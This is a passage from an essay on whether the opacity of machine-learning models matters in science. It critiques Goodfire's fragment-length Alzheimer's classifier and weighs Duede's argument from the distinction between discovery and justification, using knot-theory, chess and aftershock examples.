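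To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It drew 100 random resamples from the training data and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 of them. It then fitted a logistic regression to these 11, and did the same for the types of evidence that earlier researchers had proposed. The results on the independent group were as follows.

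| Evidence used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these together | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

An AUC of 0.56 would be barely better than guessing, and 0.95 would be excellent, so the test gives little indication of how good the fragment-length classifier is. Its interval also overlaps widely with the other two. Goodfire's claim that fragment length works better in a new group may be right, but 25 people are too few to establish it. The resampling doesn't help much, because a measure that fits the original people by chance will also tend to fit random selections from them.

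Goodfire also tested the combined classifier on data from people with Parkinson's disease. Its AUC was 0.51, which is some evidence that it doesn't respond to degenerative brain disease in general.

The more basic problem is that fragment length could differ for reasons unrelated to the disease. For instance, blood cells that burst in a stored sample release DNA, so the lengths might differ if staff handled patients' samples differently from other people's. Goodfire says its method reveals which features drive predictions, "not whether those features reflect underlying disease biology or artifacts of data collection". Testing on a second group helps because a quirk of the first group's samples shouldn't carry over, but both groups could share a problem. Goodfire also converted the measurements to rankings within each person, which should reduce such effects but doesn't rule them out.

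This result drew on much that biologists already knew. They understood how cells package DNA and had catalogued the regions of the genome where cell types differ, and cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours. Goodfire says nobody had systematically tried using fragment length for Alzheimer's. The company claims only that inspecting the model helped to decide which of many possible signals to test first. When it published the account, it said that tests in larger groups were under way.

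### Whether opacity matters when a model only suggests ideas

Duede argues that scientists can use opaque models without weakening their conclusions. The argument relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. If a hospital acts on a network's diagnosis, the diagnosis itself has to be justified, and nobody can fully justify it without knowing how the network works. But when a network only directs scientists to a promising hypothesis, they can justify the hypothesis in the usual ways, however opaque the network is.

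The knot theorem is one of Duede's examples. A reader can check the proof without trusting the network or even knowing that one was involved. Duede considers the objection that the attribution scores made the network less opaque, and replies that the scores concerned only the inputs, which were never opaque, and merely saved time. The researchers could instead have trained networks on different combinations of invariants and kept the best. With 20 invariants, for example, trying all 1,140 sets of three would be tedious but possible.

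The other example is a network that DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs, and nobody knows whether the network represents them. Duede thinks this doesn't matter, because geophysicists can judge the improved theory by whether it fits physical principles and predicts aftershocks.

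Duede's argument is right about the knots and also fits the tests of retinal features on new photographs, but it fits the chess study only partly. Someone who doubts that the queen sacrifice works can analyse the position or play it out without knowing AlphaZero's activations. But Schut and colleagues also claim that the two puzzles share one concept and that AlphaZero uses it. These claims are about the network, so justifying them requires looking inside it, and the players' better scores are only indirect evidence for them.

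In the Alzheimer's study, doctors could test whether fragment length predicts the disease in thousands of new patients without using Pleiades. If the classifier worked, they could use it for diagnosis before anyone knew why the lengths differ. The mathematicians didn't face this question in the same form because their theorem concerns relationships that follow from definitions. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether a sacrifice succeeds. But a claim about dying brain cells depends on causes in the world. To support it, researchers would have to measure fragments from such cells in the laboratory, rule out differences in how clinics handle blood, and perhaps follow healthy people to see whether the lengths change before symptoms appear. These studies would reduce link uncertainty, and Duede's argument doesn't replace any of them.

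Values also play a smaller part in chess and mathematics than in blood tests. Chess has a fixed aim. Davies and colleagues say that mathematicians can favour conjectures that seem interesting or that suggest a way to prove them, which is a judgement about what is worth knowing. A blood test for Alzheimer's raises harder questions, such as how many healthy people it is acceptable to alarm for each case found early.

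Duede says that a network's accuracy is enough reason to pursue the ideas it suggests. Whether it is enough depends on how much work it takes to test a bad idea. The mathematicians could refute their first conjecture with little effort by constructing knots. Testing a false lead about Alzheimer's could take years of collecting samples, and a network that relied on the way clinics store blood could be accurate enough to make the effort look worthwhile. A model's opacity can therefore do harm even if the model only suggests hypotheses. Inspection reduces the risk when it exposes an obvious artefact, such as a hospital tag, but differences in fragment length could come from either the disease or the handling of the blood, and the nine features look the same in both cases.
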